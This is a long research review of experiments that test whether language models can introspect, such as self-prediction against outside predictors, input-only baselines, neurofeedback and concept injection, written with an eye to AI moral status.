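A being has moral status if it deserves moral consideration for its own sake, as a dog does. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) propose using a model's self-reports as evidence about whether it has conscious experiences, desires or other states that might matter morally. They consider current language models' self-reports worthless for this, partly because of mimicry and partly because developers may have rewarded the models for claiming or denying such states.

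The researchers propose training a model on many questions about itself that have checkable answers, such as whether it knows more about one topic than another, or which part of the input most influenced its answer. They would hold back some categories of question and test whether the model can answer those too. If it can, they hope it will also apply concepts such as "pain" and "desire" to itself correctly. During training, they would limit the model's opportunities to learn the answers from outside data or its own outputs.

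For the final question, where the report comes from matters most, because nobody can check the answer to "Do you feel pain?" Accuracy and the thicker definition's comparison of reliability both depend on checkable answers, so they can help only on the practice questions. If a model writes a sad poem and then infers from the poem that it is sad, its report may just be an indirect copy of human sadness in the training text. A test that allows this kind of inference, as the temperature task does, could lead researchers to mistake imitation for evidence of feelings.

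Perez and Long suggest using a control model to measure the influence of outside information. It gets the same training on general questions, but questions about the world replace the questions about itself. For instance, "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" becomes "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Researchers would then compare how often the two models claim to have a morally significant state. Suppose the control claims to have desires in 20% of its answers and the introspection-trained model in 30%. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. Perez and Long would read a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence for the state, and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it.

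This comparison could mislead, because training on thousands of questions about "you" might teach a model to talk as though it had an inner life, which would raise the ratio without any introspection. It could help to add a second control model, trained on the same questions but with answers that are true of a different model. If this control claimed desires as often as the introspection-trained model, being addressed as "you" would be a likelier explanation than introspection. Perez and Long also note that introspection training could change the states researchers want to measure.

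How much the second-order condition matters depends on one's theory of consciousness. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it. A circuit that printed "I am in pain" whenever some activation passed a threshold would then not be evidence of consciousness, however reliably it tracked that activation. On theories that require a living body, even a clear metacognitive representation would not be enough. Zakharova's question about the subject also matters more here than in the other uses, because a report of pain raises the question of who, if anyone, is suffering, while a correct confidence score is useful whether or not there is a subject.

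## Comparing self-prediction with an outside predictor

A model's forecast of its own next answer is easy to check, unlike a report of pain, because the experimenter only has to let the model answer. Binder and colleagues, including Perez and Long, used such forecasts to test for privileged access. Much of the later evidence for and against introspection comes from variations on their design.

### How the margin works

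The experimenter chooses a property of the model's output, such as whether a number is even, runs the model on a set of prompts and records the property each time. In a fresh conversation, the experimenter shows the model each prompt and asks whether its answer would be even, without letting it write the answer first. An outside predictor, usually another language model, answers the same questions about the model. The result is

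margin = accuracy of self-prediction − accuracy of outside prediction

In an invented example, model A continues 200 number sequences, and 120 of its continuations are even. A correctly predicts whether its continuation will be even or odd for 150 of the 200 sequences, or 75%. Model B, trained on 5,000 of A's earlier answers, predicts 126 correctly, or 63%, which is 12 percentage points lower.

Always answering "even" would be right 60% of the time, so B has learned little beyond which answer is more common. Part of the margin could also be due to chance. Because A and B judged the same 200 cases, only the cases where exactly one of them was right affect the margin. If A alone was right on 48 and B alone on 24, the 95% confidence interval for the margin runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

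The question has to be about a property of the answer, because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the prompt.

### One model trained on itself, another trained on it

Binder and colleagues' models were initially poor at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on about 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. Some questions asked for the second character of the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and others asked whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. In tests of the same properties with new kinds of prompt, such as lists of animals to continue, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

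To get an outside predictor, they fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour. They did this in both directions:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model is best at predicting itself. Testing both directions rules out two other explanations. GPT-4o isn't simply the better predictor, or it would predict both models more accurately than Llama does, and Llama isn't simply easier to predict, or both predictors would do better on it. GPT-4 showed a similar advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points.

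Outside predictors did not catch up when given more training data. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Oddly, the training questions addressed the outside predictor as "you" even though the answers described another model. Binder and colleagues doubt that this matters after tens of thousands of examples, and they are probably right, but a prompt that named the target model would have settled the question.

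The trained models' predictions also reflected the probabilities of their less likely answers, although their training had included only the most likely ones. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated forecast gives "a" a probability of 70%. When the task was to continue a list of animals, Llama's forecasts were off by 8.7 points on average. The outside predictor's forecasts were off by 21.3 points, hardly better than Llama's own before training. Llama's advantage was smaller or absent for some other properties.

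### Changing the behaviour

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to prompts outside the new training data. The new data contained no predictions, so they did not train the model to describe its new behaviour.

On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

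Under the lightweight definition, this is better evidence of introspection than the margin, because the experimenters changed what the report describes and the report changed too. The evidence is only partial, since most of the forecasts were still wrong. The models also lost the ability when they were fine-tuned on more of Claude's answers. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to shift in the same way, but they did not test one.

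### Where the advantage disappeared

The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of their own response. All of these depend on a long output.

On another task, the models predicted their own behaviour well, but no better than an outside predictor did. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

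The training did not produce the general capacity for introspection that Perez and Long had hoped for. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o improved from 0.26 to 0.41 at predicting its own tokens, a task very close to its training, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its behaviour by simulating it. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones, within one forward pass. This would explain the failures on long outputs, since a model can't simulate a movie review in one pass. It also fits the calibration result, because a model that simulates its answer could have access to the probabilities of several answers. The researchers did not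 examine the models' internals, so the mechanism remains a guess.

If the guess is right, self-simulation plausibly meets the lightweight definition. The machinery that would produce "Fuji" also produces the forecast, so changing it should change both. Self-simulation may not meet the second-order condition of Singh and colleagues, because the model could represent Mount Fuji and the letter "u" without representing "Fuji" as *its* answer.

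Under the thicker definition, the result depends on what the outsider may run and how long the answer is. An outsider with a working copy of the model can simply run it. For a one-token answer, this takes about as much computation as the model's forecast of its own answer, so the outsider does better. For a 300-token story, running the copy takes about 300 passes, while forecasting the hero's name takes one. An outsider limited to the computation used by the forecast could not generate the story, so an accurate forecast would be a real advantage. Binder and colleagues' models succeeded where running the model takes little computation and failed where it takes a lot, which weakens the case for privileged access.

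### Similar models predict each other

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a different test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They suspected that the advantage Binder and colleagues found might come from differences between the models rather than from introspection, and they looked for an ability that needed no special training. All three later wrote the thicker definition with Harvey Lederman.

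They measured the same preference in two ways. For a pair of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the direct measure is the difference in the log probabilities that the model assigns to them:

ΔDirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

The other measure, ΔMeta, is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives its two possible replies, "1" and "2", when it is asked which sentence is better English. If a model's replies draw on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than another model's ΔDirect.

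But some advantage of this kind should appear even without introspection. Models that learn from similar text end up with similar probabilities, so the more alike two models are, the better one's replies should match the other's probabilities. A's replies should therefore match A's own probabilities best, since no model is more like A than A itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore looked for an extra benefit from being the *same* model. In simplified form, they fitted

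*r*(A, B) = *a* + *b* × similarity(A, B) + *c* × same(A, B)

where *r*(A, B) is the correlation between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect across the test items, and same(A, B) is 1 when A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would show up as a positive *c*. They measured similarity both by family relationship and by how closely the two models' ΔDirect values agreed.

The researchers tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The most closely related models were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For the grammar experiment, the researchers kept 294 sentence pairs on which some models disagreed. For the word-prediction experiment, they used 4,000 items made up of text from Wikipedia and recent news, grammatical nonsense, and random strings of words.

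Song, Mahowald and Hu found no same-model effect in either experiment. On grammar, the models were accurate whether measured by their replies or by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. After the researchers allowed for measured similarity between models, the match with its own probabilities was slightly worse than expected.

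In the number example, suppose model C has the same training as A except for its random starting weights, and learns to predict A from the same 5,000 answers. If C gets 148 of the 200 forecasts right, A's margin falls from 12 points to 1. Most of A's apparent self-knowledge would then be knowledge it shares with models trained the same way.

The null result is limited evidence against introspection because the questions were about English rather than about the model. A model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" by using what it has read about grammar, as a linguist would. It might do better if asked which sentence it would be more likely to write. The result does show that prompted judgments are a poor substitute for measured probabilities, which is what linguists who study language models most need to know.

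### Four tasks without special training

*Me, Myself, and π*, from March 2026, reports a positive result for models with no training in self-prediction. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and models must do them without writing out their reasoning:

- forecast a particular word of an answer they are about to write
- forecast which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning at length
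- identify which of several similar prompts led to a given response of theirs
- write clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model must guess it

Across 11 models, self-prediction was on the whole more accurate than prediction by the other models (*p* = 0.021).

The outside predictors had little information about the target, because *Me, Myself, and π* deliberately avoids fine-tuning and its published prompts include no examples of the target's behaviour. In the word task, predictors must give the word "you will output", so an outside predictor that follows the prompt literally predicts its own answer instead of the target's. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how similar the models are. A positive margin shows that models differ and that each predicts itself better than another model does, which Song, Mahowald and Hu would expect even without introspection. The clue task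 adds little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90% on it.

The dilemma task is more interesting because it asks the model to predict the result of a long computation without running it. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate choices were, so the model did more than report its first reaction. But the forecasting prompt asks it to imagine the conclusion of careful reasoning, which may have improved its judgment about the dilemma. To test this, an experimenter could give another model the same instruction, with examples of GPT-5.2's past decisions, and see whether it predicts GPT-5.2's reasoned choices equally well.

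### Knowing whether one's answer will be right

*Masked by Consensus* compares two sets of probes trained to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The first set used the model's own activations, recorded after it had read the question but before it answered. The second set used other models' activations for the same question. On the full sets of questions, the second set did about as well as the first in most cases.

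The proposed explanation is that the models agreed too often. On about 80% of factual questions, a pair of models were either both right or both wrong. An outside probe that perfectly predicted whether its own model would be right, with no information about the target, would therefore predict the target's success with about 80% accuracy.

On factual questions where the two models differed, the target's own activations did better than the outsider's in all nine comparisons, but the advantage was small. For Gemma-2-9B on a set of trivia questions, the reported figures imply a score of about 0.53 for the model's own activations and 0.50 for the best outsider's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The target's activations had no advantage in mathematics. This makes some sense, because models differ in which obscure facts they remember, while a sum that is hard for one model is usually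 hard for the others too.

On questions selected for disagreement, though, the imaginary probe that scored 80% on all the questions scores zero, because its own model is right exactly when the target is wrong. The selection makes the outsider's shortcut misleading rather than just useless, which could produce some of the gap. A fairer outsider would combine the activations of several models, and the test would use questions on which those models are evenly split.

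### Training models to explain themselves

The clearest positive results since Binder and colleagues' come from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They went beyond outputs and trained models to describe features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to one kind of input, such as the names of cities. They inserted a feature of Llama-3.1-8B into the input of an "explainer" model, which learned to describe it in words. The explainer was either Llama-3.1-8B itself or another model trained on the same examples.

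| Explainer | Match with reference description | How well descriptions of whole activations predict activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Both scores are out of 100. The target easily beats Qwen3-8B and, on the harder measure in the last column, a related model almost nine times its size. It does not beat Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu found much the same pattern but described it as an absence of privileged access, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as privileged access.

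The advantage was still useful. With less than 1% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score on the first measure. Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In this task, the experimenters give the model a pattern in its own format and ask it to translate it, so the model is not exactly noticing its own state. Training also changes the explainer but not the target, so strictly speaking, the explainer describes the model as it was before training.

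In another task, the models had to describe how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the experimenters removed a hint such as "Hint: A". After training, Qwen's descriptions were fully correct in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's in 58.1%. The margin is large, but Llama was the only outside predictor, so it is unclear how well a model closely related to Qwen would have done.

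The advantage may not extend to more varied behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to real users' prompts and measured which edits to the prompt removed them. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits. Training helped, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did.

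### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outside predictor. Binder and colleagues used distinct models, some from the same company as the target and some not, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu included models nearly identical to the target. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help a reader predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models do, even stronger ones. But all its outside explainers come from different model families, so it leaves out the similar models whose explanations are most likely to help as much as the target's own. An experimenter should include at least one closely related model, and preferably several with varying degrees of similarity to the target, to show whether prediction accuracy rises steadily with similarity or jumps when the predictor is the target itself.

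The outside predictor's knowledge matters just as much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in particular ways. When the models were given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated 0.19 with how they actually behaved. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record correlated 0.28. Claude may be a better analyst, but the models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. An outside predictor without such a record, like those in Introspect-Bench, may do worse than the target only because it has never seen how the target behaves.

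Training only one side can reverse the result. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 32.6% accuracy before fine-tuning, while Llama reached 36.6% after training on GPT-4o's behaviour. An experimenter who trained only Llama would have found GPT-4o about 4 points behind. When both were trained, GPT-4o was 13 points ahead. Training only the self-predictor would bias the result in its favour. Both predictors should get the same training examples, and the experimenter should also report their scores before training, because a skill that appears only after 30,000 examples is weak evidence about models without that training.

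A model that gives one answer much more often than others can outpredict an outsider who lacks that single fact. Suppose model A gives an even number 90% of the time and has learned to always forecast "even". An outsider without this base rate who guesses odd or even at random is right half the time. A's margin is 40 points, although its forecast is the same in every case. Giving the outsider the base rate removes this advantage, and so does using a test set with equal numbers of odd and even answers. Fine-tuning can worsen the problem by making a model's answers more uniform and so easier to forecast. Binder and colleagues checked for this by resampling their prompts so that the answers were equally varied before and after training, and their result held.

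### What a positive margin shows

A positive margin over an outside predictor is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the lightweight definition. Llama's forecasts of how it would respond to "Are you sure?" could have been accurate and caused by its actual tendency to give way, even though GPT-4o predicted Llama equally well. Conversely, a model could beat an outside predictor because its training happened to include more facts about itself. The experimenter has to change the model's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did, and see whether its forecasts change to match.

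The margin is the right measure for the thicker definition, but it only shows an advantage over the outsiders in the experiment, and only if they had at least as much computation to use. Binder and colleagues' models pass against outsiders trained on the same examples, but they would fail against anyone able to run a copy on the original prompt. Whether they would pass against a near-twin is unknown, and the results on grammar and on features suggest that the margin would be much smaller. If near-twins count as third parties, self-prediction is therefore weak evidence for privileged access. The margins can still be used more or less as reported to decide whether a company should ask its own model or train an unrelated one to predict it.

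Lindsey concludes from Binder and colleagues' result and the language study that a model has a better model of itself than other models have of it, because it has access to its own learned abstractions. Lindsey also concludes that neither result shows that a model is aware of its own processing. That seems right. Someone who grew up in a village will predict the neighbours' opinions better than a visitor can, and may do it by asking "what do I think?" and assuming that everybody agrees. This works because of what the person and the neighbours have in common, and it works even better for predicting oneself.

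## Checking whether the answer can be read from the input

Some experiments test whether a model can report a measurement of its own activations, rather than predict its output as in self-prediction tests. Those activations depend on the text the model is reading, so someone with only the text can often guess the measurement. The model may arrive at a correct answer in the same way, without access to its activations.

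Suppose one pattern in a model's activations gets stronger as sentences get longer. An experimenter measures it for 100 sentences, labels the half where it is stronger 1 and the other half 0, shows the model these examples and asks it to label a new sentence. The model may get this right by using the activation pattern, or by learning from the examples that long sentences get a 1, which a person who had never heard of activations could also do.

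### Labels made from a model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They ran first-person sentences about right and wrong acts through Llama and Qwen models, averaged the activations at one layer over each sentence, and took a weighted sum, as a probe does. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its sum was high or low. The weights define a direction in the activations. The researchers chose this direction either by training a probe to separate right acts from wrong ones or by using principal components, which don't depend on the moral labels. The first component is the direction along which the sentences' activations vary most, and each later component captures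 as much as possible of the remaining variation.

The prompt contained a series of labeled sentences, without explaining what the labels measured, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early components than on late ones, but its accuracy stayed well below the theoretical maximum. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some, but far from all, of their activations.

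The result for the moral direction is weak evidence of introspection, because a model could choose the label by judging whether the act was wrong. The results for the components look more convincing, because most components have little to do with the moral direction and no obvious meaning, so it is less clear what in the text the model could be using.

### Shuffled labels and bare words

Singh and colleagues tested both kinds of label. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still produced a direction in the activations, but one unrelated to morality. When Llama had to report labels based on this direction, its accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

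This shows that the model's success does not extend to arbitrary directions. It does not show as clearly that the model was reading the moral labels from the text, because the shuffled task may also be harder for other reasons. An arbitrary direction probably captures little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models report such directions poorly. Singh and colleagues note that a model could in principle predict the new labels perfectly, but it would have to work out the direction from at most 499 examples, with thousands of activations per sentence. It would help to know how accurately a classifier with full access to the activations predicts the labels from the same examples.

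For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on input embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and it doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Averaging a sentence's embeddings preserves a good deal of information about which words the sentence contains, but nothing about their order or what the later layers do with them. Trained on 100 to 400 labelled sentences, these classifiers matched or beat Llama's accuracy when it was given a similar number of examples. The results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

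So the components did correspond to something in the text, even though nobody had named it. The classifier did at least as well as the model with far less computation, so the model doesn't meet the thicker definition on this task. This doesn't prove that Llama used the words in the same way as the classifier, and Singh and colleagues say a better version of the task might still require privileged access.

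### Stored facts against supplied facts

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a state that seems harder to guess. They gave models false claims followed by questions. For example, they claimed that the capital of France is New York, then asked what the capital of France is. The model's stored answer, Paris, competes with the supplied one.

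To measure the competition, the researchers took the activations from one layer at one point in the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of a word in a neutral prompt. If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted those activations as encoding Paris. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of layers and positions whose activations encode it. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 questions labelled with these levels, and asked it to give the level for new questions.

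Both Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did better than the 33% accuracy expected from guessing at random among three levels. But the levels were not equally common. The published scores for always giving the most common level imply that this strategy would be right about 56% of the time on at least one of the measures, which is higher than any accuracy the two models achieved. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives each level equal weight, and on that score both models clearly beat the strategy.

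Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of just two names from each question. One classifier got the subject and the supplied answer ("France" and "New York"), and the other got the stored and supplied answers ("Paris" and "New York"). Neither got the rest of the prompt, so their inputs didn't indicate that the prompt contained a false claim.

| | Llama, stored answer | Llama, supplied answer | Gemma, stored answer | Gemma, supplied answer |
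|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's report | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier: subject and supplied answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier: stored and supplied answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers do at least as well as the models in every column. On a test set with equal numbers of each level, Llama's accuracy for the supplied answer drops from 54% to 39%, while the classifiers score 51% and 54%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be detecting how common a name is, because models recall facts about common names better and respond differently when someone contradicts them.

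The comparison favours the classifiers, though, because they learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. The classifiers may also have partly memorised the labels. The 900 examples appear to be 300 questions in three versions each, with the false claim stated flatly, credited to a reliable source or credited to an unreliable one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the names in the model's examples separate from those in its test questions, but Singh and colleagues describe only a random split of the 900 examples. Unless they also kept the versions of each question together, about three-quarters of the test items had the same names as a training item. The table shows that the names carry information about the levels, but not that an outsider with the same 30 examples would match the model. Rerunning the classifiers with 30 examples and a split by question would test that.

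In the current version of the paper by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 47% to 45% when the examples and the test questions presented the false claim in different ways, so the models were not relying on phrases such as "according to an anonymous Reddit post". Each model also predicted its own levels better than the other model's on 356 cases where the two differed. But in all of these cases Gemma's score was extreme and Llama's was near zero, so each model would do better on itself if it just tended to give answers typical of its own scores. Testing an embedding classifier on the same 356 cases would help to settle whether this explains the result.

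In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected activations that encode the supplied answer into the model as it read the question. The text stayed the same, but Gemma rated the supplied answer's dominance as high 47% of the time, up from 17%. Across both models and both measures, the injection moved the reported level by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.09 for an injection that encoded an unrelated name. The models' reports therefore depend on activations that represent the supplied answer. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be computing its rating from the names, and that the injection disturbs this calculation. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede that ordinary processing could explain the shift.

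These ratings are also hard to treat as reports of a current state, because the researchers measured dominance while the model reasoned its way to an answer, but in the test the model gives a number without reasoning first. The model is therefore predicting what a different run would show, much as in the self-prediction experiments.

### Keeping the text fixed

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. After the labelled examples, the model had to write a sentence that would get a particular label, and often succeeded. For the moral direction, it could do this by writing about a kind act. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters supplied the sentence. Aoki and colleagues argue that even this version has a loophole, because the model's activations may reflect a plan to write something kind while it processes the supplied sentence.

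Their September 2026 redesign, the fixed-sentence experiment described earlier, replaces the labelled examples with an unexplained score out of 100, which a probe computes from the model's activations after each of 50 turns. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B at five layers each. The probes measured positive sentiment in film reviews, moral acceptability, or the truth of factual statements. Under normal scoring, a higher probe reading earned a higher score. The other two conditions used reversed and random scores. A model that can control the state should end with a higher probe reading under normal scoring than under reversed scoring. The researchers also asked the model, outside the feedback loop, whether the sentence was positive, acceptable or true.

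For film reviews at the middle layer, the probe readings rose in all three conditions, including the random one. Across all settings, 45 of 120 comparisons between normal and reversed scoring showed a significant difference in the expected direction. By topic, these were 24 of 40 comparisons for film reviews and 8 of 40 for factual statements. By model, they included 19 of 30 for Qwen3-8B and 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, under half a standard deviation for the probe readings. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help, since only 38 of 120 comparisons were then significant.

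Forty-five significant results are too many to attribute to chance, so the feedback did change the activations. But in at least eleven of the 60 comparisons of probe readings, the difference clearly went the wrong way, with one-sided *p*-values above 0.99. This looks more like a side effect of the scores than like control. Suppose the average film-review sentence starts with a probe reading of 0.6. Normal scoring then fills the conversation with numbers around 60, and reversed scoring with numbers around 40. If high scores work like praise and make the model process the sentence more positively, the readings in the two conditions will diverge in the expected direction even if the model controls nothing. If the average starts below 0.5, they will diverge in the wrong direction. To test this, the experimenter could replay the scores from one session in another, where they no longer depend on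 the model's activations.

### What a null result can show

A model could report a state that it can't control, just as people can often tell that their heart is racing without being able to slow it down. Even outside the feedback loop, Aoki and colleagues asked about the sentence ("negative or positive?"), not about the model's activations. The experiment therefore adds little evidence for or against accurate self-reports.

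The weak result on control could mean that the models had no access to the state, that they had access but no control, or that they did not work out what the score measured. Ji-An and colleagues point out that neurofeedback with people and animals typically runs for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain, whereas the weights of these models stay fixed throughout. Aoki and colleagues accept that failure on their task does not rule out the ability.

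A null result is more informative if the experimenter shows that success was possible. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) does this for self-reports. Ferrara injected a direction associated with descriptions of pain into Llama and Qwen models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. The models almost never mentioned pain. But a probe on their activations at the start of the report could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, so the activations contained the information. Ferrara also trained versions of the models to report the condition, using transcripts with identical text in every condition. The smaller models then identified pain correctly on every task held out from training. The question was therefore answerable, and the original models' failure to mention pain is evidence that they don't report this state without training. For the neurofeedback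 task, the equivalent would be to train a model until it can raise its score while repeating the sentence.

### Building an input-only baseline

An input-only baseline is the best score anyone can get without access to the activations. Standard checks on self-reports may not show that this baseline is needed. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether reports agree with interventions and with other ways of reading the model, whether they stay the same when the question is reworded, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that labels sentences by judging whether the act they describe was wrong could do well on most of these tests.

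To build a baseline, the experimenter can proceed as follows.

1. List everything the model reads or writes before its report, including the labelled examples and any reasoning. The baseline may use all of it.
2. Split the data so that different versions of the same item never appear in both the training and the test set. Give the baseline the same number of labelled examples as the model, and then many more as a separate comparison.
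3. Try several methods, starting with the most common label. Then try simple features such as sentence length, a classifier on input embeddings, and a different language model given the same prompt. Choose the best on separate validation data.
4. Train a classifier on the activations with the same examples. If it also fails, the task is too hard for the model's failure to mean much.
5. Score the model and the baseline on the same items, with equal numbers of each label, and count the items that only one of them gets right.

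Training the baseline on many examples shows how well the label can be predicted from the text, while training it on only the examples the model received shows whether the model has an advantage over an outsider with the same information.

If the baseline does well, the experimenter can look for test items on which the text is misleading, such as the long sentences with a weak length pattern from the earlier example. The experimenter should then compare the model with a new baseline, because choosing items that the old baseline gets wrong guarantees that the old baseline will do badly. Better still, the experimenter can set the state at random and keep the text identical, so that no baseline that reads only the text can do better than chance.

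Tests that inject a state need an extra control, because the injection can change what the model writes before its report. Ferrara had each model reread its transcript without the injected direction and answer the same question. Only the difference between the two sets of answers can count as evidence of access to the state. In the one setting where Llama named pain, it did so in 4 of 120 trials with the direction present and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone.

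### What beating the baseline adds

The lightweight definition does not require a model to beat the baseline, but the comparison can reveal a gap in the evidence that the state caused the report. In the temperature task, the state affects the text and the text affects the report, so reading the text is a legitimate way for the state to affect the report. In Ji-An and colleagues' task, the sentence comes first and affects both the activations and the report, so the model may get a correct label from the sentence without using the measured activations. This is less likely if the model beats a strong baseline.

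A tie between the model and a reader of the text doesn't show whether the model's internal state caused its report. When a model reads about someone telling a baby "I hate you", it may represent the act as wrong in the activations that the probe measures, and choose its label on that basis. The report would then be accurate and caused by the state, even though a reader of the text could do equally well. To test this, the experimenter has to change those activations while keeping the sentence the same, and see whether the label changes.

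The thicker definition requires the model to outperform the baseline, but doing so shows only that the model does better than the kinds of text reader the experimenter tried.

Beating the baseline adds little evidence for the second-order condition, because a mechanism like the threshold rule described earlier could also beat every reader of the text.

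## Changing an internal state and asking the model about it

Readers of the text did well in the experiments on sentence labels because the reported activations depended on the sentence. An experimenter can break that link by adding a pattern unrelated to the text to the model's activations, and then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey introduced this test, called concept injection, and most later experiments use a version of the same prompt.

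### The procedure

Suppose the concept is bread.

1. The experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it would start to answer.
2. The experimenter does the same for many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for bread. The result is a steering vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
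4. On injection trials, software adds a multiple of the bread vector to the activations, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials it adds nothing.
5. Another language model grades the answer.

The multiple is the injection strength. A weak injection has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the model ramble about bread or produce garbled text. The Claude models Lindsey tested did best at intermediate strengths, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

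An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, and only then named the concept. In one answer where the concept was "amphitheaters", the model first denied any injected thought, then used the word for no apparent reason, remarked "wait, that's odd", and claimed a detection. This answer failed because by then the model could have noticed the strange word in its own text.

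### Accuracy, grounding and internality

That rule comes from the third of Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness. The first criterion is accuracy. The experimenter knows whether a concept was injected and which one, so those parts of the model's answer are easy to check. Much of the rest is harder to check. For example, Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", and nobody knows whether anything in the network matched that description.

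To test grounding, the experimenter runs the same prompt with and without the injection, and with different concepts, and sees whether the description changes.

Internality excludes reports that the model bases on its own earlier words. Lindsey's example is a model that notices its earlier replies look strange and concludes that someone has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. The conclusion may be correct and useful, but anyone could have drawn it from the transcript. Comșa and Shanahan's temperature task fails this criterion by design, since the model is supposed to judge the temperature from a sentence it wrote.

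### What the Claude models noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. None of the models Anthropic had publicly released claimed a detection in 100 control trials.

Both figures are uncertain. The test used 50 concepts. If each was tried once, 20% is ten successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Lindsey also chose the layer and strength that gave the best results, which inflates the 20% a little. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

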